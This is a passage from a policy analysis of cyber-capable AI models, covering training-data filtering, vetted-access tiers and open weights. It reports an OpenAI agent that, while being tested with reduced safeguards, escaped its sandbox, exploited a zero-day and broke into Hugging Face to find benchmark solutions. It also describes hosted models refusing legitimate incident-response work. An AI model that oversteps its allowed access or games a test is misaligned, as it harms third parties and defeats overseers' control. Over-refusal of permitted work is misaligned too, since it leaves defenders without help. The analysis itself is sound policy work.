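Filtering the training data has had the best results so far. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. They flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then used a small language model to select which flagged documents to drop. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

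They then retrained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of biological-threat text for up to 10,000 steps, and the models remained substantially resistant throughout. Earlier methods applied after training had seldom lasted more than a few dozen steps, and filtering outperformed the ones they compared it with by more than a factor of ten.

Ten thousand steps take little compute for a model this small. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a day's work for a single modern data-centre chip. The experiment shows that restoring a filtered skill takes much more training than undoing a refusal, but not that it is beyond the means of a criminal group with a budget, let alone a state.

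The researchers also found that filtered models could still use the missing dangerous information when it was in the prompt or when they could look it up with a search tool.

A newer approach would give the developer two models from one training run. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, steered what a model learned about biology into a designated part of its weights and then deleted that part. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many training steps as after a standard unlearning method. A developer could, in principle, publish the model without the deleted part and offer the complete one under vetted access. But the experiment used a model with only 254 million parameters, so the result may not hold for a leading coding model.

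### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

These experiments removed knowledge of biology, and there are several reasons to expect less when the skill is hacking.

The texts that matter most for biological weapons are fairly specialised, and a filter on the training data can recognise many of them. A model trained without them can't easily work out their contents from the rest of its data. Much of hacking, by contrast, is programming. A filter can remove tutorials on writing exploits, but removing everything about how programs use memory would ruin the model's ability to program.

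The weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found also matters more in hacking. A would-be bioterrorist has to find the dangerous text before giving it to the model. But an attacker who wants to break into a program often already has the most important information, the program itself, and routinely gives it to the model.

Restoring the skill should be easier too. A model can practise hacking on capture-the-flag exercises, which a computer can mark automatically by checking whether the model obtained the flag. OpenAI used such exercises when it retrained gpt-oss to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. In biology, finding out whether a procedure works usually takes a laboratory.

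Some offensive skills may be easier to leave out of a model than others. Stealth, which hardly improved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, depends partly on knowing particular security products, so a developer may be able to leave it out. This is an untested guess.

### Moonshot's comparison

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Moonshot AI. In October 2026 the company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model on tasks. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company said the model was available immediately through its own services and promised to publish the weights by 4 November.

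According to Maier's account of the announcement's cybersecurity section, Moonshot saw the model become steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training grew. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Maier takes this to mean that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, which seems generous given the security tasks. For the version it intended to publish, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

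It then compared this version with one that kept the security data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. The software had its usual protections against exploits switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Within three attempts, the version with the security data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the reduced version solved 81.0 percent.

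Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model still succeeded at about four in five. More attempts could make up much of the difference. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the filtered model would succeed in about 43 percent of single attempts, compared with 54 percent for the unfiltered one, and would need between four and five attempts to do as well as the unfiltered one did in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the filtered model may no longer be able to do some of them, however many attempts it gets. Even so, an attacker working on their own hardware can usually make a few more attempts.

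The filtered model still seems to be very good at programming. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 75.5 on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.2. These scores come from launch charts by Alibaba, a competitor of Moonshot, reproduced in TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*. Coding scores for the version that kept its security data would show how much the filter lowered coding performance.

This fits the argument that hacking is hard to separate from programming, though it is one comparison on one company's private test. The test gives the model the source code, a hint and the program, which is most of what it needs, so it may understate the effect of filtering on tasks that rely more on memory. On the other hand, both scores are for the models as Moonshot trained them, and they don't measure how cheaply a user could retrain the published weights to recover the missing 9.5 points. O'Brien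 and colleagues treated that as the main question, but it may hardly matter for a model that already solves 81 percent of the tasks.

Moonshot defends publication mainly by comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with other models. It aims not to publish weights that would push the limit of cyber capability further, and it claims that the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This argument measures marginal risk against closed models, which are poor substitutes for weights that an attacker can run privately. A better baseline for misuse would be the open-weight models that people could already download. Moonshot says the new model is stronger at hacking than Kimi K3, so it could add substantial risk on that measure while easily meeting the company's rule.

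Nobody outside Moonshot had checked the two scores when the company published them, as The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* noted. Moonshot still deserves credit for reporting both, since the lower score alone would have looked like the result of a successful filter.

### Tencent and Alibaba

Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, released its model Hy4 on 4 November 2026. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company had limited the model's security training to defensive work, such as finding software flaws and helping to fix them. The Straits Times article of the same title lists exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing among the subjects Tencent filtered out.

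Sunil and Baptista also report that Tencent's security staff tested the model and found no evidence that it would give intruders more help. The finding is hard to interpret without knowing what they compared the model with. Tencent promised to publish the weights later, along with a report on its safety tests, which could also clarify how the company drew its line in practice. The model card for an earlier version, *Hy4 Preview*, lists security experts among the staff who helped build the training data. Their involvement is compatible with purely defensive training, but the card doesn't show whether the training was limited to that.

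Defensive and offensive material looks hard to separate. A model that can find flaws can do the first part of an attacker's work, and defenders routinely use penetration testing and reverse engineering. If the leading open-weight models are no longer trained in these skills, the next company in Hugging Face's position may have no model that can help.

Alibaba released its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November as a hosted model without published weights, but promised open weights for smaller models in the series. It also filtered its training data to remove offensive skills while keeping defensive ones, according to a *South China Morning Post* report cited by Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. TecAdmin found no technical report or model card for Qwen4-Max at its launch, so outsiders had no details of the filter and no equivalent of Moonshot's two scores.

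It is unclear how much concern about hacking influenced Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights. The journalists Ding and Anderson group the decision with Tencent's and Moonshot's measures and link all three to a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of some offensive AI tools. But *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* recounts that Alibaba had kept its Max models closed from the start of the line in January 2025 until it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max earlier in 2026. Keeping the most valuable product closed is a normal commercial choice, and Alibaba may simply have returned to it.

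Publishing only the smaller models is also a weaker precaution than it was when GPT-2 was released, because a small model from this year can be more dangerous than a large one from last year. Qwen3.8-27B has less than one-eightieth as many parameters as Qwen3.8-Max and runs on a consumer computer, yet it ranked third among open-weight models on a general capability index.

No one is known to have independently tested the reductions at any of the three companies. A useful test would retrain the published weights on hacking exercises with a realistic budget and measure how far the skill recovers. Only Alibaba could run or permit such a test on Qwen4-Max, since nobody else has the weights.

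In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. It spent the time testing the model and strengthening its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Before publishing, the company also warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems, as Ding and Anderson report. Users can remove any refusals Z.ai added in those two weeks. The warnings may do more lasting good, because flaws that organisations have repaired stay repaired even if users remove the model's refusals.

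## How vetted access works and how it leaks

Moonshot's filtered model still solved four in five exploit tasks, so leaving offensive cyber skill out of a model is not yet a reliable way to keep it from attackers. Under vetted access, the developer keeps the skill in the model and relaxes the safeguards only for applicants who pass its checks. Ideally the developer would know whether each user has permission to attack a given system and intends to stay within that permission, but none of the checks measures this directly.

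### One request, from application to suspension

Suppose a small penetration-testing firm, hired to test a retailer's network, finds an outdated server and wants Claude to write a working exploit for it. Claude probably won't do this on an ordinary account. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its public models as conservative and says they block most cyber work. SecurityWeek reports that ordinary users of Claude Opus 5 could search source code for flaws but not run penetration tests or generate exploits. The firm therefore applies for vetted access under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

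An administrator submits one application for the whole firm and chooses a tier. Writing exploits falls under Red Team Access, the middle of three tiers. Because the work is for a client, the firm will need a second approval for external use. This allows the retailer to receive the finished report, but not to prompt the model or see its raw output.

Next, for the identity check, the administrator provides a government photo ID, perhaps with a live selfie, and the company's legal name, address and registration number. This can establish that the person matches the document and that the company exists, but it provides very little evidence of intent, because a criminal can hold a genuine passport and register a genuine company.

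The check of purpose relies mostly on the firm's history. A small firm without an industry accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and have public information about its services. It also needs two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months. Someone inventing a company to get access would have to start a year ahead and find two certified people, which should deter most opportunists. But a firm's history doesn't prevent an employee from misusing the model once the firm has access.

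The firm must also attest that it has certain security controls, including background checks, company-managed devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and login methods that resist phishing. These make it harder for an outsider to take over an account. But the firm is reporting on itself, so the attestation's value depends on whether anyone verifies it.

Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. Firms that qualify for Defense Access, the lowest tier, get it while they wait. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

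After approval, the administrator assigns access to a separate workspace and adds the people who need it, up to 75 for this tier. If the firm exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until the number of people is back within the limit. The cap limits how widely access can spread inside the firm, but Anthropic depends on the administrator to choose the right people.

Filters check prompts and outputs, and a user's access tier determines how much they block. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multistage operations, with five attempts at each of ten challenges. Without vetted access, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access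 they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

That last result is 68 percent, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the model's success rate with no safeguards as 67.6 percent, so the Red Team filters did not lower the success rate on this test. They still block some actions in real time, such as deploying ransomware, but for most offensive work, protection now comes from choosing the right users and monitoring what they do.

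Anthropic keeps data for monitoring, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 30 days as the default retention period for Mythos models. Some customers are exempt, and a planned system would keep the data in the customer's own cloud while automated monitoring runs on it. Logs are much better evidence of intent than an application form because they record what the user tried to do, but they lack context. A reviewer who saw the tester's agent breaking into a server would need to know which servers belong to the retailer to recognize that the agent had attacked someone else's.

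If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it can narrow or withdraw the firm's access at its sole discretion. This stops future requests, but whoever has already obtained an exploit from the model keeps it.

Even an approved OpenAI user gets the relaxed safeguards only after turning them on for a request. For OpenAI's most specialised cyber model, API requests must also come from an internet address on an approved list, so a thief with a stolen key would need to send requests from one of those addresses.

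### Anthropic's list of partners

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it initially gave access to organisations it had chosen, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic listed Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company looked for organisations whose software, if attacked, could cause a catastrophe. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to allocate limited places, but it favours large organisations. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers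 and maintainers would probably need such capabilities.

In the same announcement, Anthropic conceded that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos-class model. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reports that Fable 5 blocks some high-risk requests and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. The release may be compatible with the earlier statement, though it looks like a quick change of mind. Anthropic had said that good safeguards must be both strong and precise, and a filter can be strong but imprecise if it also blocks a lot of legitimate work.

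Anthropic then offered Mythos in a narrower form. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how business customers can run the model inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code and suggests patches. Customers get the restricted model's results but cannot direct it freely.

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its existing verification programme and opened all three tiers to applications. Glasswing members moved to the highest tier, Specialized Access, and needed no new approval for the models they already used. That tier is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews applicants to it together with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), by 30 November verified public-sector teams could use Mythos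 5.2 in Amazon's cloud region for US government work.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, an identity check open to anyone who did security work. According to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), users uploaded a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed, and then had fewer requests refused.

A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out plans to expand the scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." It promised clear, objective criteria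 and more automated checks.

OpenAI's scheme contrasted clearly with Anthropic's list, and an AFP report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard compared the two. But OpenAI's thousands of verified users did not automatically get GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI first released it to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and Willison pointed out that anyone wanting the best tools still had to fill in a separate form.

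Trusted Access became the set of rules for Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products, as OpenAI explains. In August the company split access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a test of how often each model goes along with advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login:

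| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0 percent |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3 percent |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0 percent |

Blue makes almost no difference here because it removes only the separate filters around the model, and the model's trained refusals still stop nearly all of these requests. OpenAI trained another model, the Cyber model, to get past those refusals. The test measures willingness to comply rather than skill, and GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the Cyber model on some of OpenAI's tests of finding flaws and writing exploits.

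The terms for GPT-6 Astra were tighter at first. On 1 September, Fortune (2026) reported that only a small group of "alpha testers" would get its full cyber capabilities, including the US government and companies already in Trusted Access. OpenAI declined to name the companies. By late 2026, organisations with Daybreak Red could use Astra with fewer refusals, but users with only Blue had the same safeguards as the public.

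OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced another specialised model on 5 November. To use it, organisations need Daybreak Red access and then separate approval for the model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's statement that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, but only a limited number of Red customers initially got GPT-6 Cyber.

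The main terms in late 2026 were as follows.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals doing security work | Incident response, malware analysis and checking flaws, with Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Deploying ransomware, testing high-risk safety systems |
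| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Uses banned in every tier, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Reduced refusals on Astra, and all specialised cyber models |
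| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber without separate approval, and any unauthorised testing |

There is an exception for Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval, who can get fewer refusals on the original GPT-6 Astra.

### Who decides who may defend themselves

The two companies began with different ideas but now have rather similar systems. Both let individuals apply for a defensive tier and reserve offensive work for organisations. Anthropic is now more open in one respect, because an independent researcher with Defense Access can use Mythos with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, while the same person with Daybreak Blue gets Astra with the standard safeguards.

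The programmes are also closer in head count than their names suggest. If each of the roughly 200 Glasswing partners filled 25 seats in the Specialized tier, about 5,000 people would have access to Anthropic's least restricted models. Many of OpenAI's "thousands" have access only to the lower tier.

OpenAI's objection to deciding centrally who gets access seems sincere for the identity check, but it doesn't describe the upper tiers very well. OpenAI assesses applications for those tiers partly on the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community. That is a judgement about who matters, much like Anthropic's choice of partners whose failure would affect 100 million people. Anthropic's published list of acceptable certificates, registrations and test reports is arguably closer to the objective criteria that OpenAI promised.

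I don't think either company could avoid this, given that somebody has to decide which evidence is good enough.

 

Axios describes the result as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, where access to a model now counts alongside talent and data.

### Whether it is as safe as withholding

Vetted access can't be quite as safe as keeping a model entirely private, because each new user adds a way for the capability to get out. How much less safe it is depends on how often each kind of leak happens, and most of the evidence is in the providers' own logs.

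The simplest leak is an approved user who breaks the rules. OpenAI makes business applicants accept a published policy that bans, among other things, unauthorised access, credential theft and help for sanctioned groups. This gives the company grounds to act, but a dishonest applicant will accept the policy too. An attacker may also join an honest organisation. Happe and colleagues note that state-linked hacking groups have used language models in schemes where attackers apply for jobs to get inside a target. The same method could get an attacker hired by a firm with access. Anthropic requires background checks for its two upper tiers but does not list them for Defense Access.

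Resale and sharing extend access to still more people. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to pass on access without permission, but they allow approved partners to build services on their models. OpenAI also lets partners use its cyber models in security products and in work for clients. The provider may never deal with these clients directly, so it relies on the partner to notice a bad one. Anthropic reduces this risk considerably by not allowing clients to prompt the model.

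Providers' abuse reports show that people misuse ordinary accounts. Happe and colleagues cite an influence operation that Anthropic described in March 2025, which used about 100 fake social media accounts, and a June 2025 OpenAI report that found attackers starting to explore penetration testing with language models. Both predate the vetted programmes. Happe and colleagues call JadePuffer, from July 2026, the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model. Such an attack isn't by itself evidence of a leak from vetted access, since attackers can also use public or open-weight models.

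### An invented example with 10,000 applicants

False and stolen identities are as much a statistical problem as a forgery problem. Suppose a programme has 10,000 applicants, 20 of them malicious, and its check correctly classifies 95 percent of honest applicants and 95 percent of malicious ones.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Honest | 9,481 | 499 | 9,980 |
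| Total | 9,482 | 518 | 10,000 |

The check stops 19 of the 20 attackers but also turns away 499 honest people, who make up more than 96 percent of those rejected. Rejection is therefore very weak evidence of bad intent, even though the check is fairly accurate.

Making the check stricter has a limited benefit because it also turns away more honest applicants. Suppose it catches 99 percent of attackers but rejects 20 percent of honest applicants. The expected number of attackers who get in falls from 1 to 0.2, and the number of honest people turned away rises from 499 to 1,996. Whether the stricter check is worth it depends on how much damage one attacker could do with the model and how much the extra 1,497 defenders would have protected.

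Letting rejected applicants reapply admits more honest users and more attackers. If the 499 honest applicants each try once more, about 474 get in. If all 20 attackers try up to ten times each, with an independent 5 percent chance each time, about eight get in. With a seven-day wait between attempts, ten attempts take nine weeks. Real attempts aren't independent, since a reviewer who remembers a bad application will probably reject it again, while a forgery good enough to pass once will probably keep passing. A provider should therefore review an applicant's earlier attempts along with the new one.

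Honest users' accounts are also a risk, because thieves can take them over. If one in 1,000 approved accounts were stolen each year, that would be about nine accounts, compared with the single attacker who passed the check. This is a good argument for account-security rules such as short-lived keys and the hardware security keys that OpenAI has required for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September 2026.

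### Filters, thefts and copies

A user who fails the check can still try to get past the filters on the public version. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so someone who reliably bypassed the filters on Fable, the public version, would have much of the capability that vetting is meant to restrict. A model's name is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. On CyScenarioBench, the generally available Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 percent with its safeguards off, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 percent.

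The strict programmes of late 2026 mostly control who gets a model with weaker safeguards, while the public uses the same or a similar model behind stronger ones. A fair comparison with withholding a model has to include both vetted users and the public. The original Glasswing arrangement, with no public version of Mythos, was much closer to withholding than the system that replaced it.

Checking users also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment (behaviour the developer or user did not intend) as well as from misuse. The July break-in at Hugging Face began with OpenAI's own agents, so denying all outside access to the models would not have prevented it. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added a simulation of that incident to training and increased monitoring for rule-breaking.

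Theft of the weights would be the most damaging leak, because it would remove the same controls that publication removes. No theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but this is only mildly reassuring because a theft may go undetected. A provider that withholds its model entirely also faces this risk. Vetted access may increase the risk if the provider serves the model from more data centres, but customers who only send prompts never receive the weights.

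Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, needs only an account. A vetted account would be especially useful for this because it gives access to hacking work that filters block for the public. Providers can look for unusual volumes of similar requests, but a legitimate agent scanning a large codebase also sends many of them.

The US claim that Moonshot drew on Claude Fable 5 in this way for Kimi K3 should be treated as an allegation. Proving it would take records linking the requests to Moonshot and evidence that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the answers. Similar test scores would not be enough, because two companies can reach similar results independently.

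Fable 5 was open to the public, so the claim, even if true, would not show a failure of vetting. It would instead point to a weakness in Fable's filters, which block hacking requests but allow ordinary programming. Much of the skill of hacking comes from programming, so a competitor could learn a good deal from answers the filters are supposed to allow.

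## What vetted access gives defenders compared with open weights

Checks that keep attackers out also burden defenders. A security team with its own copy of the weights needs nobody's approval and can work on machines with no outside connection. A team with vetted access usually gets a stronger model but has to accept the provider's terms, which hinder some kinds of work more than others.

| What open weights give defenders | Can vetted access supply it? | Reason |
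|---|---|---|
| No gatekeeper | Not at all | The provider approves users and can suspend them |
| Secret code and live evidence stay in-house | Partly | The provider can limit what it keeps, but the material normally passes through its service |
| Adaptation | Partly | The provider can offer retraining or special versions, but decides which changes to allow |
| Stable versions | Partly | The provider can promise to keep a version running, but a government may overrule it |
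| Low cost | Fully, if the provider subsidises it | Occasional users also avoid paying for hardware |
| Research on the model itself | Partly | Outsiders can study the model only as far as the provider agrees |

A filter can still block requests from a user who was approved in advance. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, complained about tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads or getting your account flagged" during an attack.

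Secrecy is harder to judge because it conflicts with monitoring. The logs that help a provider catch misuse also expose honest customers' data, and evidence from a break-in often contains passwords and customer records. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* notes that Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 only if it could log conversations and have people review them. PromptArmor thinks many organisations could not accept this for incident data. Anthropic plans a system that keeps logs in the customer's own cloud, which would reduce the conflict.

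A team with the weights can retrain the model on past flaws in the team's own software, or remove a refusal that stops the model from reading malware. A provider can also reduce refusals for its customers, as OpenAI has done with its specialised cyber models. But a provider will probably do this for needs that many customers share, so a team defending an unusual industrial controller may wait a long time.

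A downloaded model also stays as it was when the team tested it. LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité* reports that recent versions of Claude Opus seem to have become more restrictive about reverse engineering. A malware analyst at Open Analysis Labs said that Kimi K3 now behaves as he had expected Opus to by 2026. That is one user's impression, but if it is right, a team that had built its procedures around the older Opus would have had to change them.

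Open weights are free to download, but large models are expensive to run. Saxe writes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that GLM-5.2 needs about eight NVIDIA H200 chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, eight cost about $2,600 for a four-and-a-half-day emergency or $210,000 for a year. Someone who scans a small program twice a year would probably pay less for a hosted model.

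Outside researchers can study closed models if the developer agrees. After the July break-in, OpenAI arranged for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to assess its models' behaviour. But researchers who have a model's weights can choose their own experiments, including altering the model to see what stops working.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype could exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI reduced their refusals and ran them without the filters used on its public service (OpenAI, 2026). The models could reach only an internal server that supplied software packages. They found a zero-day in that server's software, used it to get onto the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the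 test.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions by the agent between 9 and 13 July. The agent took over a code-testing sandbox on another company's infrastructure and worked from there. It then attacked the software Hugging Face uses to process uploaded datasets. One flaw let it read files on the machine, including access tokens, and another let it run its own code. It collected more credentials and moved through several internal clusters (groups of linked servers) over a weekend. The only customer content it opened was five datasets that seemed connected to the test.

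Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* on 16 July 2026, before it knew who the attacker was. According to the disclosure, a language model that sorts security alerts helped flag the break-in. Staff then sent more than 17,000 recorded events to leading commercial models for analysis. The logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. In a later account quoted by PromptArmor, the company named the models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable and said they had refused "a large part" of the work.

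The staff switched to GLM-5.2, running on the company's own servers. Agents built on the model went through the whole log and reconstructed the order of events. They listed the credentials the attacking agent had touched and the traces that could be used to detect it elsewhere, and they separated real damage from decoys. The attacker had split up and encrypted many of its commands, and the staff deciphered most of these with open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would have expected, and none of the attacker's data or the credentials in it left the company's systems.

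This account comes from the company itself, whose business depends on open models. The account gives no error rate for the analysis, which also left some things uncertain. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training institute SANS, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agent had scattered pieces of benchmark code that staff could not tell from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder). Lee co-wrote a review of the incident for heads of security, and the Hugging Face team checked it.

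### Closed weights, filters or missing approval

The filters were the immediate cause of the refusals. If Claude had answered, the staff could have done the analysis without open weights. On 30 June, Anthropic said it had deliberately set the filters on its newest models to block some requests that were probably harmless, according to the technology news site The Stack. A request had to look "very clearly safe" to get through, and a log full of exploit code does not.

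Prior approval might have helped with some of the work. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access programme only after the incident. PromptArmor points out that Anthropic's programme at the time covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable 5. Users had also reported blocked requests even on models with relaxed filters. Since October, Anthropic's lowest tier has covered incident response and malware analysis with Mythos as well, so the same request should now be less likely to be blocked.

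Applying for access during an attack is a poor plan because a review can take longer than the recorded intrusion, which lasted about four and a half days. Lee advises heads of security to use a tested model as their fallback, not an exception process.

The remaining difficulty came from the weights being closed. Hugging Face could not switch off the filters itself, and even if a hosted model had answered every question, the company would have had to send stolen credentials to another firm during the break-in.

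The attacker in this case was running on closed models whose developer had removed the usual protections for a test. Hugging Face's first account had suggested that the attacker might have used a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model without restrictions, and the case is still often used to show that attackers have unrestricted models while defenders do not. Criminals may well have the advantage that Hugging Face described, but this incident is not an example of it.

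Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 is awkward for the proposal to publish weights by default but keep strongly offensive models closed, because GLM-5.2 is good at hacking. A threshold low enough to count it as strongly offensive would have kept its weights closed, and Hugging Face would have needed a weaker model. A higher threshold would have allowed publication, but attackers could then have used the model too. Hugging Face was also lucky that the model was available in time, as Z.ai had released it only about a month before the attack.

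Defenders can use a hosted model alongside one they control. Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, calls the time lost to refusals of legitimate work a "safety penalty". Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент* that David Bianco, a Talos researcher, recommends that security teams keep a model they control. A team can run it on its own hardware or on rented servers, and automatically send it only the requests that the usual hosted model refuses. Organisations in the same industry could also share one, if they agree beforehand who gets priority when several are under attack. Bianco suggests that teams start by measuring how often their current model refuses legitimate work.

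This arrangement seems sensible. Hugging Face gives similar advice and adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". But such a backup exists only if some developer publishes a good enough model.

### What Mozilla got from Mythos

Mozilla provides the best evidence for vetted access. Anthropic gave it an early version of Mythos Preview while keeping the model from the public. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in the first evaluation with the model. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026, and in TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, 2026).

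VPNCentral's *Mozilla Fixed 423 Firefox Security Bugs in April* gives the total for all of that month's releases, including bugs found by testing methods other than Mythos. According to the article, many of the flaws were in hardened parts of the browser that fuzzing covers unevenly. Browser makers have relied for years on fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes.

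These results are more convincing than a benchmark score because Mozilla's engineers accepted the findings and shipped repairs. But they don't show how many of the 271 flaws an attacker could have exploited, or how many the same engineers would have found with a weaker model and equal effort. Holley warned that teams may have to put everything else aside for this work, so the engineers deserve some of the credit. Few small projects could spare the staff, and repairing flaws takes longer than finding them.

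An open-weight model probably could not have matched this in April 2026. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and was only about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Mythos had clearly beaten in AISI's tests.

The choice between open and closed models is closer for routine analysis. LeMagIT reports that Anna Pham of the security company Huntress gave Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same malware analysis task. Claude was faster, but K3 needed fewer than half as many calls to outside tools and found a technical marker that Claude missed. This was a single comparison, and Sonnet isn't Anthropic's strongest model.

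Mozilla was also close to an ideal customer for vetted access. Firefox's source code is public, so sending it to Anthropic revealed no secrets, and the engineers could plan the work with access already arranged. Mozilla needed the best available tool for finding unknown flaws, and vetted access served it very well. Hugging Face was handling an emergency with confidential evidence and a model that would not answer. It needed a reasonably capable model that it could trust with its data, and having the weights met that need.

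The programme's overall achievements are harder to judge, because Mozilla was one of roughly 200 partners. Companies that keep much of their code private, such as Apple or JPMorganChase, have to decide how much of it to submit, and may not get the same results. Counts of repaired flaws from several of these companies would show whether Mozilla's experience is typical.

### Saxe's argument

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, argues that restricting the best models hurts defenders more than attackers. He wrote this soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, apparently while US export controls were blocking Mythos.

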